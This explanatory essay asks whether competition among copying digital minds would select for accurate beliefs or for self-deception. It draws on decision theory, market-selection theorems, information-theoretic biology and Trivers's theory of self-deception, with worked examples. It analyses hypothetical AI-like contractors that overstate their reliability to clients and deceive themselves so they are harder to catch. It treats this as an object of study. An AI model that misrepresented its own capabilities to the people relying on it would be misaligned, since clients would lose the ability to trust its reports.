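# Truth-Seeking and Self-Deception in Future Minds Shaped by Competition

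## What is being asked, and the ideas the answer needs

Biologists and philosophers have long argued about why people deceive themselves and how well evolution equips any creature to see the world accurately. The same questions arise about minds that do not exist yet. If the minds of the long-term future run as software, copy themselves and compete for the resources they need to keep running, some ways of forming beliefs will be more useful to them than others. Accurate beliefs might be the most useful, but on some subjects convenient false beliefs might be more so. A mind's opinion of itself is an obvious candidate.

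A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an AI or an emulated human brain, so someone could in principle copy, edit and inspect it. Suppose two lineages of digital minds, each copied from a single original, bid for the same engineering contracts. Both finish 80% of their jobs on time. The accurate lineage knows this and tells clients so. The overconfident lineage believes its rate is 95% and quotes that figure. Clients who cannot check the figures pick the overconfident lineage slightly more often, and its members use the extra income to make more copies of themselves.

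A small advantage in each round is enough to make one kind of mind far more common than another. Suppose that in each round of bidding the average overconfident mind leaves 1.1 successors and the average accurate mind leaves 0.9. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, after twenty rounds the overconfident minds outnumber the accurate ones by (1.1/0.9)²⁰, or about 55 to one. If the penalties for late jobs are heavy enough to swap the two figures, the accurate minds outnumber the overconfident ones by the same ratio. This is selection, the process by which some kinds of agent become more common because they survive, earn, win or get copied more than others.

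Which lineage spreads is a forecasting question, and the answer depends on what clients can check, how much harm mistakes do, and how else overconfidence affects a mind. Whether it would matter if the overconfident lineage spread is a question about value, which no forecast can settle. Someone could be sure that self-flattering minds will take over the economy and not care, because the minds are content and the bridges stay up. Someone else could consider that outcome very unlikely but a grave loss if it happened. People easily confuse the two questions, usually by assuming that whatever wins must have deserved to, or that truth is so valuable that it will survive.

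### A future of copying and competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why competition among such minds could be so severe. A copied mind needs no childhood and can start work at once, so a population of them might double in days or less, which is faster than any economy grows. Unless something limits copying, income per mind falls until it barely covers the cost of existing, and minds can no longer afford expensive habits.

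Bostrom worries that the expensive habits may include everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, minds save money by hiring specialised modules to handle their arithmetic, their conversation and eventually their decisions. Minds that keep doing these things themselves are outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but drudgery replaces whatever they once did for its own sake. His list of those activities includes love, jokes, philosophy and scientific discovery, so curiosity could be lost too. The two lineages raise a different possible loss, in which minds stay conscious and capable but are wrong about themselves. Neither of Bostrom's scenarios depends on false belief.

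Bostrom points out that the losers of a competition could live on in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. He also warns against assuming that an outcome is good because the fitter side won. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved itself fitter, but its victory would not be good. He challenges the assumption that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere desirable, but does not claim that his scenarios will happen.

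Which lineage wins also depends on who does the selecting, not just on how fierce the competition is. The two lineages meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many successors they leave, and successors inherit them. But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, warn against inferring much from that. Responding to an argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance, they say that selection by foresighted agents may look more like the domestication of animals, in which breeders can choose for docility. They do think the danger is serious if AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. As with domestication, clients who wanted honest estimates and could test for them would select for accurate contractors.

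Nor is it certain that competition will go on. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The model case is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers around them, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win the fights over territory. Assadi names three things that could stop a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. If competition is bound to prevail without any of them, a lower bound follows:

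P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

A person who puts each factor at one half must accept at least a one in eight chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. The halves are only an illustration, and Assadi recommends no particular estimate. But anyone who wants to dismiss an evolutionary future has to be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will appear and last. A world government that held for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a small fraction of the time left to life on Earth.

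So every forecast about the two lineages is conditional on minds continuing to copy themselves and compete for scarce resources, with no authority strong enough to set the terms. An evolutionary future in this sense need not be bad or produce deluded minds.

### The seller and the pump

People often use "false", "mistaken" and "deceived" interchangeably, but the argument depends on distinguishing them. An accurate belief is one whose content, or whose stated probability, fits how things are. Suppose a woman sells water pumps, three in ten of which crack within a year. If she thinks that about three in ten will crack, her belief is accurate. If she knows this and still promises her customers that the pump will last, she is engaging in knowing deception, which means misleading others while keeping an accurate belief oneself.

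Now suppose the factory switched to a cheaper seal and told nobody. The seller believes the pumps are sound and says so. She is merely mistaken, and when cracked pumps come back she changes her mind. Her beliefs are truth-tracking because they change when the facts change, even if late. If she takes a pump apart to find out what went wrong, she is also truth-seeking, whether she does it out of curiosity or to save on refunds.

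A self-deceived seller gets the same returns and stays convinced that the pumps are good. The seller decides that one customer must have run the pump dry and another over-tightened the fitting, and leaves the workshop's letter until after the trade fair. Self-deception is this kind of biased handling of evidence. It leaves a mind sincerely believing something that it would benefit from believing or from having others believe. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) starts from a minimal version, a false belief that someone keeps against the evidence because of some motive or emotion. It then describes disagreement over whether the process is intentional and whether it ends in belief at all. For a question about selection, the sincerity matters most. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel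 and Trivers (2011) proposed that self-deception evolved because it spares people the telltale signs of a conscious lie.

A useful illusion is a false belief whose content helps its holder succeed. The self-deceived seller has one if her confidence closes sales and the refunds stay small. If the refunds bankrupt her, she is still self-deceived, but her illusion isn't useful. Useful illusions can also arise without self-deception. An employer might hide the complaints from its sales staff, who then earn good commissions because of a false belief they did nothing to protect. If the staff were digital, the employer could edit their memories instead.

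The difficult part of that definition is the word "because". In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett describe how a false belief can accompany success without being adaptive. They borrow a story from the philosopher Stephen Stich about a man named Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. Believing that it left an hour later would have saved him, but only by luck, and selection favors what helps reliably. A false belief may also be a by-product of something useful. McKay and Dennett compare this to a car mirror that gives the driver a wider field of view but, as a side effect, makes other vehicles look farther away than they are.

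The overconfident lineage could be like the mirror. It may skip costly self-testing, which would let it bid lower and win on price. Its inflated opinion of itself would then be a side effect of the saving. To find out, one would have to correct that opinion in many cases, change nothing else, and see whether the lineage stopped winning contracts. McKay and Dennett applied requirements of this sort to a long list of candidate false beliefs, and concluded that only positive illusions, meaning flattering views of oneself and one's prospects, were adaptive in their own right. The lineage's overconfidence is an illusion of this kind.

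### One act, many beliefs

Selection acts only on what a mind does, which depends on its beliefs and goals together. A mind's success is therefore weaker evidence that its beliefs are true than it seems.

Suppose an animal finds some poisonous berries. As food they are worth 4 units to it, but the poison would do it 20 units of harm. An informed animal believes the berries are poisonous, weighs a loss of 20 against a gain of 4, and walks on. A fussy animal believes they are harmless, but it dislikes the taste so much that it weighs a loss of 6 against the gain of 4, and it walks on too. Both survive, so selection favours neither, even though the fussy animal is wrong about the poison. Each animal has a belief-value package, a combination of beliefs and goals that produces its behaviour, and selection acts on the package as a whole.

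This equivalence has limits. In a hard winter the same berries might be worth 8. The informed animal still leaves them alone, but the fussy animal eats them and dies, because the food is now worth more to it than avoiding the taste. Even then, the survivors need not have true beliefs, since an animal with a dislike worth 25 would avoid the berries in any season without knowing that they kill. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson states the general principle with the same restriction, that evolved creatures should act roughly as if they combined accurate beliefs with a desire for many descendants, at least in the environments that selected them.

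Something close to the berry case happens in laboratories. Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, let rats drink sweet saccharin water and then infused either lactose, which adult rats cannot digest, or lithium chloride, which is toxic to them, into their intestines. Both treatments taught rats to avoid saccharin. But when the experimenters put saccharin straight into the animals' mouths, only rats that had received the highest dose of lithium chloride showed more of the gaping that rats direct at disgusting tastes. That dose also made rats less willing to work for a sip, while lactose did not. Nobody knows what a rat believes about saccharin, so the parallel with the berries is loose. Still, it took a second, well-chosen test to reveal a difference in what was driving the animals that could not be seen from intake alone.

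In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga draws a far more sceptical lesson. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who runs from a tiger. Paul might run because he wants to pet the tiger and thinks running away is the best way to do it, or because he thinks the tiger is the signal to start a race. Since many false beliefs would make Paul run, Plantinga argues, his adaptive behaviour is a poor reason to think his beliefs are mostly true. One objection is that this might work for one act but hardly for a whole life. Plantinga replies that Paul could think every plant and animal around him is a witch, and so be wrong about all of them while still behaving sensibly.

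The petting story breaks down if Paul meets a tiger in a cage or has to warn his children about one, because his odd beliefs then produce odd behaviour. The witch story holds up better because its false part doesn't affect what Paul does. He still tells tigers from trees and knows which of them bites. But that also means the story can't serve as a model for a useful illusion. Paul's belief in witches persists because it does him no harm, whereas the overconfident lineage's error is supposed to bring in work.

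Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a belief is partly defined by what it disposes its holder to do, given the holder's desires and other beliefs, so we can't assign a brain state any content we like and expect the same behaviour. They add that once a lineage depends on beliefs to guide its behaviour, as birds depend on wings, those beliefs need to be roughly true where survival and reproduction depend on them. This seems to answer wholesale scepticism. It still allows local exceptions, which Boudry and Vlerick accept, such as when one kind of error does far more harm than another. It also doesn't let us infer a particular belief from a particular success.

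The same applies to the contractors. A mind that promises to finish nineteen jobs in twenty on time might believe its record is that good, might know its real record and lie, or might know it and want the work badly enough to risk the penalties. If clients have only the bid to go on, all of these minds win the same contracts, so a market full of bold bidders would not prove that the winners had deceived themselves.

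## The case that competition favours accurate beliefs

A mind with inaccurate beliefs makes worse choices, and if competition is strong enough, minds that make worse choices are copied less. By this reasoning, minds with accurate beliefs should eventually become the majority. Robin Hanson has made roughly this forecast, and theorems in decision theory, financial economics and evolutionary biology seem to support it. The theorems are sound, but they rest on assumptions that competing digital minds might not satisfy.

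### Hanson's dream time

Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argues that people alive now act on false beliefs more often, and with larger consequences, than people of any other era. Most of his reasons concern old instincts in new circumstances. People are now rich enough to act on crazy beliefs and still live long, happy lives. Knowledge has grown so fast that hardly anything seems too absurd to consider. People evolved to flatter themselves because it impressed their allies, and the same habit now affects how they vote and what they spend on medicine. People are also swayed by eloquence as well as logic, and today's professional storytellers are far more skilled than any our distant ancestors heard.

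Hanson expects this to end. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Economic growth must therefore slow almost to nothing eventually, but population growth need not. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster than the rich societies around them, and if nobody stops them, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy. Income per person will then fall to near subsistence. Hanson thinks the people of that world will be basically happy, and that adaptation will have restored a "clear-headed relation between behavior and reality". He later revised this forecast.

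The sum shows that growth must stop, but not that population will catch up. That will happen only if fast-growing groups remain free to grow and their descendants still want to. Hanson himself makes an exception for "strong central controls". A commenter on the essay thought such controls likely, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes them problems. The commenter expected some regions to be crowded and others roomy, which seems at least as plausible as subsistence everywhere. But the wish to multiply should last better among digital minds than among humans, because a copied mind starts out with exactly the wishes of its original, whereas a Hutterite's children can leave the colony.

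Poverty makes mistakes more dangerous to a mind, but it can also make the truth too expensive to find out. A mind that earns 100 and needs 99 to keep running can't survive a mistake that costs it 2, while a mind that earns 200 can easily absorb the loss. But if finding out the truth also costs 2, the poorer mind can't afford it.

Hanson's account of the past complicates the forecast further. He says that human foragers, who lived near subsistence for a long time, held many misconceptions, which rarely did them much harm. He also thinks people became overconfident in order to make others confident in them. If the old conditions return, we should expect behaviour to suit its surroundings again, along with whatever illusions are harmless or useful there. Hanson also counts "non-adaptive values" among the delusions of our time, and his leading example is that rich people have few children. But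 a couple who prefer to have one child need not hold any false beliefs, so a return to adaptive values would not necessarily make beliefs more accurate.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly. These can stop working when conditions change, as a dislike of the taste of poisonous berries does in a hard winter. A mind that knows its goal can work out what to do in conditions its ancestors never faced. Hanson expects this knowledge to evolve in both biological and artificial descendants, and under almost any government, because minds whose rulers ration reproduction will evolve to win the rulers' favour. The only way he sees to prevent this is to stop evolution altogether, which would require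 a civilisation-wide government and might leave a society that slowly decays.

The argument is good where environments vary a lot, and proofs that general agents need a model of their world may strengthen it. It has less force in a narrow niche. A mind that only checks invoices has little use for a theory of its own purposes, and the minds that please a ruler best might be those that sincerely believe in the ruler's greatness. A mind can also know what it wants and still overrate its ability to get it. The overconfident contractors could know that they want more copies of themselves but be wrong about how often they finish on time.

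### The value of looking first

Hanson's argument is informal. Decision theory offers a more exact one, though it concerns a single mind acting alone. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that others had reached this result earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

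Suppose a contractor can accept or decline a job that will gain 10 if it goes well and lose 8 if it goes badly, with equal chances. Accepting without knowing more is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, which beats the 0 from declining. If a free test shows in advance how the job will go, the contractor can accept after a good result and decline after a bad one. This raises the average to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the test is worth 4.

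The general proof follows the same pattern. Someone who chooses before looking must pick one act to cover every possible result. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and can still make the blind choice every time if nothing better turns up. Let f(j, k) be the expected payoff of act j when the test gives result k, multiplied by the chance of that result. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

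The left side is the value of looking before choosing (5 + 0 in the example), and the right side is the value of choosing without looking (5 − 4).

The two sides are equal when no result would change the decision. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the contractor's average to 3.2. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the contractor should accept the job whatever the result. So Good's theorem gives a mind no reason to learn things that won't affect what it does. Bostrom (2012) makes a similar distinction in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expects agents with almost any goal to seek many kinds of information as a means to it, but sees no general reason for them to want knowledge they can't use. His example of the opposite strategy is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own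 brain.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, list the proof's assumptions. Looking must be free, take no time and rule out no other opportunities, and it must not affect the events on which the payoffs depend. The agent must maximise expected payoff and update by conditionalisation, meaning its new probability for any claim is its old probability for that claim given what it has just learned.

The conclusion most commonly fails when information isn't free. It isn't worth it for the contractor to pay 5 for a perfect test, and *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* makes a similar point about organisms, which can rarely gather information for free. Good's theorem can also fail for agents whose beliefs are too vague to be represented by single probabilities, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?*. It can fail among rivals too. In *The value of information in signals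 and cues*, Lachmann (2013) gives an example in which an animal ends up worse off for knowing more.

Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case. Someone glances at an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, and can place the hand only to within one position either way. If it points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the glance makes "even" look likely when the truth is odd. At every even position, the glance makes "odd" look likely instead. Anyone who plans to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. The case depends on a disputed view of what someone learns from a blurry glance, but it shows that the argument for getting more information has to assume the agent understands the limits of that information.

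The assumption about updating matters most for self-deception. Suppose the contractor reads every test result as a pass. It accepts every job, earns 1 on average, and gains nothing from a test that would have been worth 4 to an honest reader. Good's theorem doesn't show that selection will produce honest readers, but it does let us calculate the loss from dishonest reading, which is 4 per job here. A self-deceiving contractor has to gain at least that much from its self-deception elsewhere to make up the loss.

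### How a small error compounds

Suppose two agents, A and B, bet in every round on whether some event will happen. Each bets everything it has, split between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. The event's true probability is 0.6. A believes it is 0.6, and B believes it is 0.7.

When the event happens, A's wealth relative to B's changes by a factor of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. When it doesn't, the factor is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. The prices of the bets drop out because both agents face the same ones. B therefore gains on A in six rounds out of ten, and an observer who watched a few rounds would probably think that B was the better forecaster. But A gains more in the other four. The average change in the logarithm of their relative wealth is

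0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.0925 + 0.1151 = 0.0226 per round

This quantity is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to B's beliefs. In general, if outcome s has true probability pₛ and an agent believes qₛ, it is

D(p‖q) = Σₛ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ)

Relative entropy is zero when an agent's beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. If both agents were wrong, the one with the smaller relative entropy would gain on the other at a rate equal to the difference.

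After n rounds, A has typically gained on B by a factor of e^(0.0226n), which is roughly tenfold after 100 rounds and six billionfold after 1,000. Through luck, B is still ahead of A in about 13% of runs after 100 rounds, but in fewer than one in a thousand after 1,000.

The loss from an error grows roughly with the square of the error. If B believed 0.61, it would lose only about 0.0002 a round, and A would need about 11,000 rounds to gain tenfold on B. If B were certain that the event would happen, it would stake everything on "yes" and go bankrupt the first time it was wrong. The overconfident contractors, who believe 95% when the truth is 80%, would fall tenfold behind the accurate lineage within about 17 rounds if they had to bet on their own punctuality in this way. This kind of selection therefore removes large errors much faster than small ones.

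### Do markets weed out the mistaken?

Economists began arguing in the 1950s that markets drive out foolish firms and investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the idea to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, among others. Alchian compared the market to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Similarly, competition can favour only the most accurate minds that exist, and these may not be very accurate.

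It took decades for anyone to prove a version of the claim. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth, and the rest are driven out. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, meaning markets in which traders can bet on every possible turn of events. For example, a trader who underrates the chance of drought will sell drought insurance too cheaply. When droughts come more often than the trader expected, wealth passes to the buyers.

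*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) analyses an economy of investors who bet as A and B do. The price of a bet is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and their shares of wealth change from round to round exactly as the probabilities of rival hypotheses change under Bayes' rule. The price comes to reflect more accurate beliefs as the investors who hold them grow richer, though if every investor starts out wrong, it settles on the least wrong belief.

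Even among Bayesian traders who will all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknowns to estimate learn a little more slowly, and the delay is enough for the others to drive them out of the market. By the same reasoning, a trader who started with the correct beliefs and never tried to learn would beat every learner, at least until the world changed. These markets therefore reward accurate beliefs, and they reward truth-seeking only when traders have no quicker way to acquire such beliefs.

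The proofs rely on several conditions, and mistaken traders can survive when any of them fails. The simplest example involves patience. In a bounded economy with complete markets, a trader's survival depends on the index ln β − D, where β measures patience and D is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. Traders whose index is below the highest one vanish. A trader can therefore make up for less accurate beliefs by saving more. B loses 0.0226 a round to A, so it can keep pace by reinvesting 2.3% more. If A reinvests 90% of its wealth each round, B needs to reinvest just over 92%.

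A mistaken belief can itself make an investor save more. Blume and Easley describe an incomplete market with only one asset, which doubles investors' money each period. One investor knows this, and another is convinced that it triples. The optimist expects a higher return and so saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that accuracy gives investors an advantage only if they can bet on what they know. Here the accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist, and a suitable extra asset could reverse the result. An accurate investor who saved as much as the optimist would keep pace but never pull ahead, because the two would be making identical trades.

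Traders can also prosper by underestimating risk. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) modelled traders who misjudge how much returns vary, and so take on too much risk and earn higher average returns. As long as these traders don't affect prices, they can come to hold most of the wealth. Blume and Easley object that a group can't take over a market without moving its prices, and once prices reflect the group's mistakes, other traders can exploit those mistakes. They also reject the suggestion that a few lucky noise traders could keep the group wealthy, because if the number of traders is fixed and each one's share of wealth eventually falls towards zero, the group's share must fall too. This seems right about a whole economy, but a deluded lineage could still prosper for a long time in a market much bigger than itself.

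The most damaging exception can arise even when markets are complete and prices adjust. Standard models use a single number for how much people dislike risk and how unwilling they are to postpone consumption. Recursive preferences let the two differ. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) found that the less accurate trader can then dominate, or both can survive, across broad ranges of plausible settings. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains why. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns the premium for bearing its risk. The extra volatility slows the growth of the optimist's wealth, but the prospect of high returns can also lead the optimist to save more. The combined effect always favours the accurate trader under standard preferences, but not always under recursive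 ones.

Suppose output varies by about 2% a year, and traders have a risk aversion of 10 and are quite willing to postpone consumption when returns rise (an elasticity of 2). QuantEcon's formulas imply that a trader who overestimates annual growth by a fifth of a percentage point takes over the economy from one who estimates it exactly right.

In each of these cases the mistaken trader wins because of what its mistake leads it to do, such as saving more or bearing more risk. An accurate mind could do the same things for other reasons. Blume and Easley point out that a trader with correct beliefs and the highest savings rate in the market has the fastest expected growth in its share of wealth. If digital minds vary enough, or if somebody can edit their patience and taste for risk, such minds should eventually appear, and they should win where markets are complete. This is the best reply for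 a defender of accuracy, but it requires selection to have enough time and variety to produce the right combination. Where markets are incomplete, accurate minds may only do as well as mistaken ones.

### Cues, copies and shared luck

The same mathematics applies in biology, without assuming that the competitors have beliefs. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) consider organisms that live for one year and must develop early in life into one of two forms. One form suits, say, wet years and the other dry ones, and an organism with the wrong form dies without offspring. A lineage that produces only the form suited to the likelier weather will go extinct the first time the other weather comes. If 60% of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run produces 60% of its offspring in the wet form. A lineage that produced 70% in the wet form would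 fall behind by 0.0226 a year, just as B does.

If the organisms in this model can sense a cue that predicts the weather, such as the temperature in spring, the gain in long-run growth equals the mutual information between cue and weather, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the weather. If wet and dry years are equally common, a perfect cue doubles the lineage's growth each year, and a cue that is right 80% of the time adds about 21%. The number of offspring in a good year does not affect these figures. When the wrong form is a disadvantage but not fatal, the gain is smaller, and uncertainty about the environment still sets an upper limit on it. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) adds that the gain is also smaller when the information takes resources to acquire, arrives late or is hard for the organism to use, and that no experiment had yet shown whether real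 bacteria reach the limit.

This supports truth-tracking in a strong sense, because the gain depends on how closely an organism's responses follow the facts. But it assumes that every member of the lineage shares the same luck. Bergstrom and Lachmann give drought as an example and contrast it with predation, which kills one animal and spares the next. The difference could matter a great deal for minds that copy themselves.

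Suppose thousands of copies of A and B each bet on a separate event at even odds, and the winnings pay for more copies. Each lineage's growth then depends on its members' average return. The average return per unit staked is 2 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 1.04 for A and 2 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 1.08 for B, so B's lineage grows faster despite its mistaken belief. Blume and Easley's point about noise traders doesn't change this result, because it applies to a fixed number of traders, while a growing lineage keeps spreading its risks more widely.

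However, the fault lies in A's decision rule, the step that turns beliefs and stakes into an action. Splitting the stake is sensible when all members share the same luck, but too cautious when they don't. A lineage that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and bet its whole stake on it would average 1.2 and outgrow both of the others, even with four in ten of its members going broke in every round. B's error helps only because it partly corrects a bad rule. Whether selection would correct the rule or favour the error depends on which change is easier to make.

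Copies that gather their own evidence may have a further advantage. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that the fitness gain from signals that cells sense individually is, on average, greater than the signals' mutual information, because cells that get a better reading by chance leave more descendants.

The case for accuracy among competing minds is strongest where a mind's earnings depend on the facts. A lineage that builds bridges should be right about steel, but it could be wrong about the origin of the universe for a million years without losing anything by it. The case is less clear for a mind's beliefs about itself, because its earnings depend partly on what others think of it. The contractors' clients pay for confidence, which nobody does for B in the betting model.

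Clients could also make overconfidence expensive by charging every bidder 100 for each late job and letting bidders add the expected cost to their price. The overconfident lineage expects to be late on 5% of jobs, so it adds 5 to each price. It is actually late on 20%, so it pays an average of 20 per job and loses 15. The lineage will shrink unless its confidence brings in extra business worth more than 15 per job.

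## The case that competition favours self-deception

The overconfident contractors lose 15 on every job because they expect fewer penalties than they end up paying. A contractor that knew its real record could quote the same flattering 95% and still set its prices to cover the penalties. So self-deception can spread only if believing the figure brings an advantage that merely quoting it does not. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that the advantage might be avoiding detection, since a mind that believes its own false claims is harder to catch than one that knows it is lying.

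### From a foreword to a theory

Trivers argued in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that because deceit occurs throughout animal communication, selection should favour animals that are good at spotting it. That should in turn favour deceivers who hide some facts and motives from themselves and so can't give them away.

*The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000) argues that an animal living alone has little or nothing to gain from misrepresenting the world to itself. Self-deception can become useful around other people, because they notice the products of someone's conscious mind sooner than they notice anything unconscious. The conscious mind can therefore serve partly as a social front, holding the false version of events while the true version stays out of awareness.

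Trivers uses himself as an example. Over some forty years, he found that he unconsciously stole pens, lighters and chalk, and he knew it only because his pockets filled up. He once took a Jamaican school principal's keys. Because he is unaware of taking things, he can be sincerely surprised if anyone challenges him. But the habit also works against him when he pockets his own chalk while lecturing and then has none to write with.

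The same logic covers flattering self-images and people's theories of their own relationships. Trivers cites a survey in which 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession, so at least 44% of them were wrong. A husband and wife may each believe that they are selfless and the other is selfish. Trivers also lists sources of self-deception that don't depend on deceiving others, including conflict between genes inherited from the mother and from the father, and optimism that helps people persevere. The genetic conflict would have no obvious counterpart in software, but deceiving others would have one wherever minds have to persuade one another.

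### Why a sincere believer is harder to catch

Suppose the woman who sells water pumps knows that three in ten will crack but promises otherwise. She is under stress, because customers who find out will be angry. Her eyes may shift, her voice change and her palms sweat. She also has to remember both the truth and what she said instead. Customers who have lost money to liars learn to watch for such signs.

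Von Hippel and Trivers list three advantages of self-deception over lying: fewer telltale cues, less mental effort and milder retribution. A seller who sincerely believes her pumps are reliable shows none of the stress of lying and has only one story to remember. When a customer brings back a cracked pump, the seller's surprise is real, and people tend to punish a mistake less than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves display more confidence than is justified, and that others reward confidence even when no particular lie is involved.

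Prices can reveal deception just as bodily cues can. If a contractor promises 95% punctuality but charges enough to cover a record of 80%, its prices show that it doesn't believe its promise. A self-deceived contractor believes the promise and sets its prices to match. This makes it more convincing, but it also loses money because its prices are too low to cover its actual delays.

### How a mind fools itself

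Philosophers have found the idea of lying to oneself paradoxical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-deception has traditionally been modelled on deception between two people, in which one intentionally gets the other to believe something the first knows to be false. If the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, that person has to both believe and disbelieve the claim, and be fooled by a trick they know they are playing.

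Trivers's 2000 paper avoids this problem by dividing the mind into parts. His main evidence is an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who played people recordings of voices and measured the electrical response of their skin, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some participants denied that a voice was theirs even though their skin reacted as if it was. People started to deny their own voices after the experimenters made them feel bad about themselves, and to claim other people's voices after being made to feel good. The skin responses suggest that some part of the mind keeps the correct answer, although such a response is well short of a belief.

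A simpler possibility is that the mind never records the truth. Suppose a contractor has a large archive in which half the jobs went well, and it opens files at random. If it always reads five files, good jobs are in the majority half the time. If it stops as soon as good jobs outnumber bad ones, or after five files, it ends with a majority of good jobs about 69% of the time (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16). It has read every file correctly and holds no contradictory beliefs.

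Stopping early, however, makes the contractor overconfident only if it also fails to allow for how it chose what to read. A mind that weighed its evidence properly would treat one good file as weak evidence in favour and several bad files as strong evidence against, and its confidence wouldn't rise on average.

People can also deceive themselves through what they notice and remember. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, mention a study of managers who stayed overconfident by misremembering feedback on their past performance. They also cite a 1995 experiment in which 94 people negotiated the settlement of a fictitious lawsuit. Players who learned their side before reading the case disagreed more with their opponents about what was fair than players who learned it afterwards. Both groups read the same documents, so they must have read them differently. A later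 replication found an effect about half as large.

### When self-deception pays

Let G be what a mind gains if others accept its false claim, and P the penalty if they catch it. L is the chance that they catch a knowing liar, and S the chance that they catch a sincere believer. A liar's average payoff is

(1 − L) × G − L × P = G − L × (G + P)

A self-deceiver's is the same with S in place of L, minus C, the cost of acting on the false belief. The pump seller pays C when she installs one of her own pumps at home. Self-deception therefore beats lying when

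(L − S) × (G + P) > C

As a made-up example, let the gain be 10, the penalty 15 and the cost 3, and suppose that others catch 10% of sincere believers. If they catch 40% of liars, the left side is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, which is more than 3, so self-deception does better. If they catch only 15% of liars, the left side is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, which is less than 3, so lying does better. The two strategies do equally well when others catch 22% of liars.

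This version counts only the better chance of escaping detection. If E is the mental effort of lying, and sincere believers pay a smaller penalty Q, the condition becomes

L × (G + P) + E − S × (G + Q) > C

If the audience still catches only 15% of liars but fines sincere believers 5 instead of 15, and the effort of lying lowers the liar's payoff by 1, then the left side is 3.75 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.25, and self-deception is narrowly the better strategy. Several small advantages can together favour self-deception even when none of them would be enough alone.

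A mind can also tell the truth, an option that discussions of the theory tend to neglect. If an honest mind gets neither the gain nor the penalty, its payoff is 0. In the original example, the self-deceiver averages 10 − 0.1 × 25 − 3 = 4.5, while a liar facing the more alert audience averages exactly 0. Self-deception can therefore be worthwhile where lying no longer is. But it has to beat honesty as well as lying, and honesty is often harder to beat.

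### What the experiments found

For decades the theory rested mostly on anecdote and analogy. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, quote von Hippel and Trivers admitting in 2011 that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Several teams have since investigated this.

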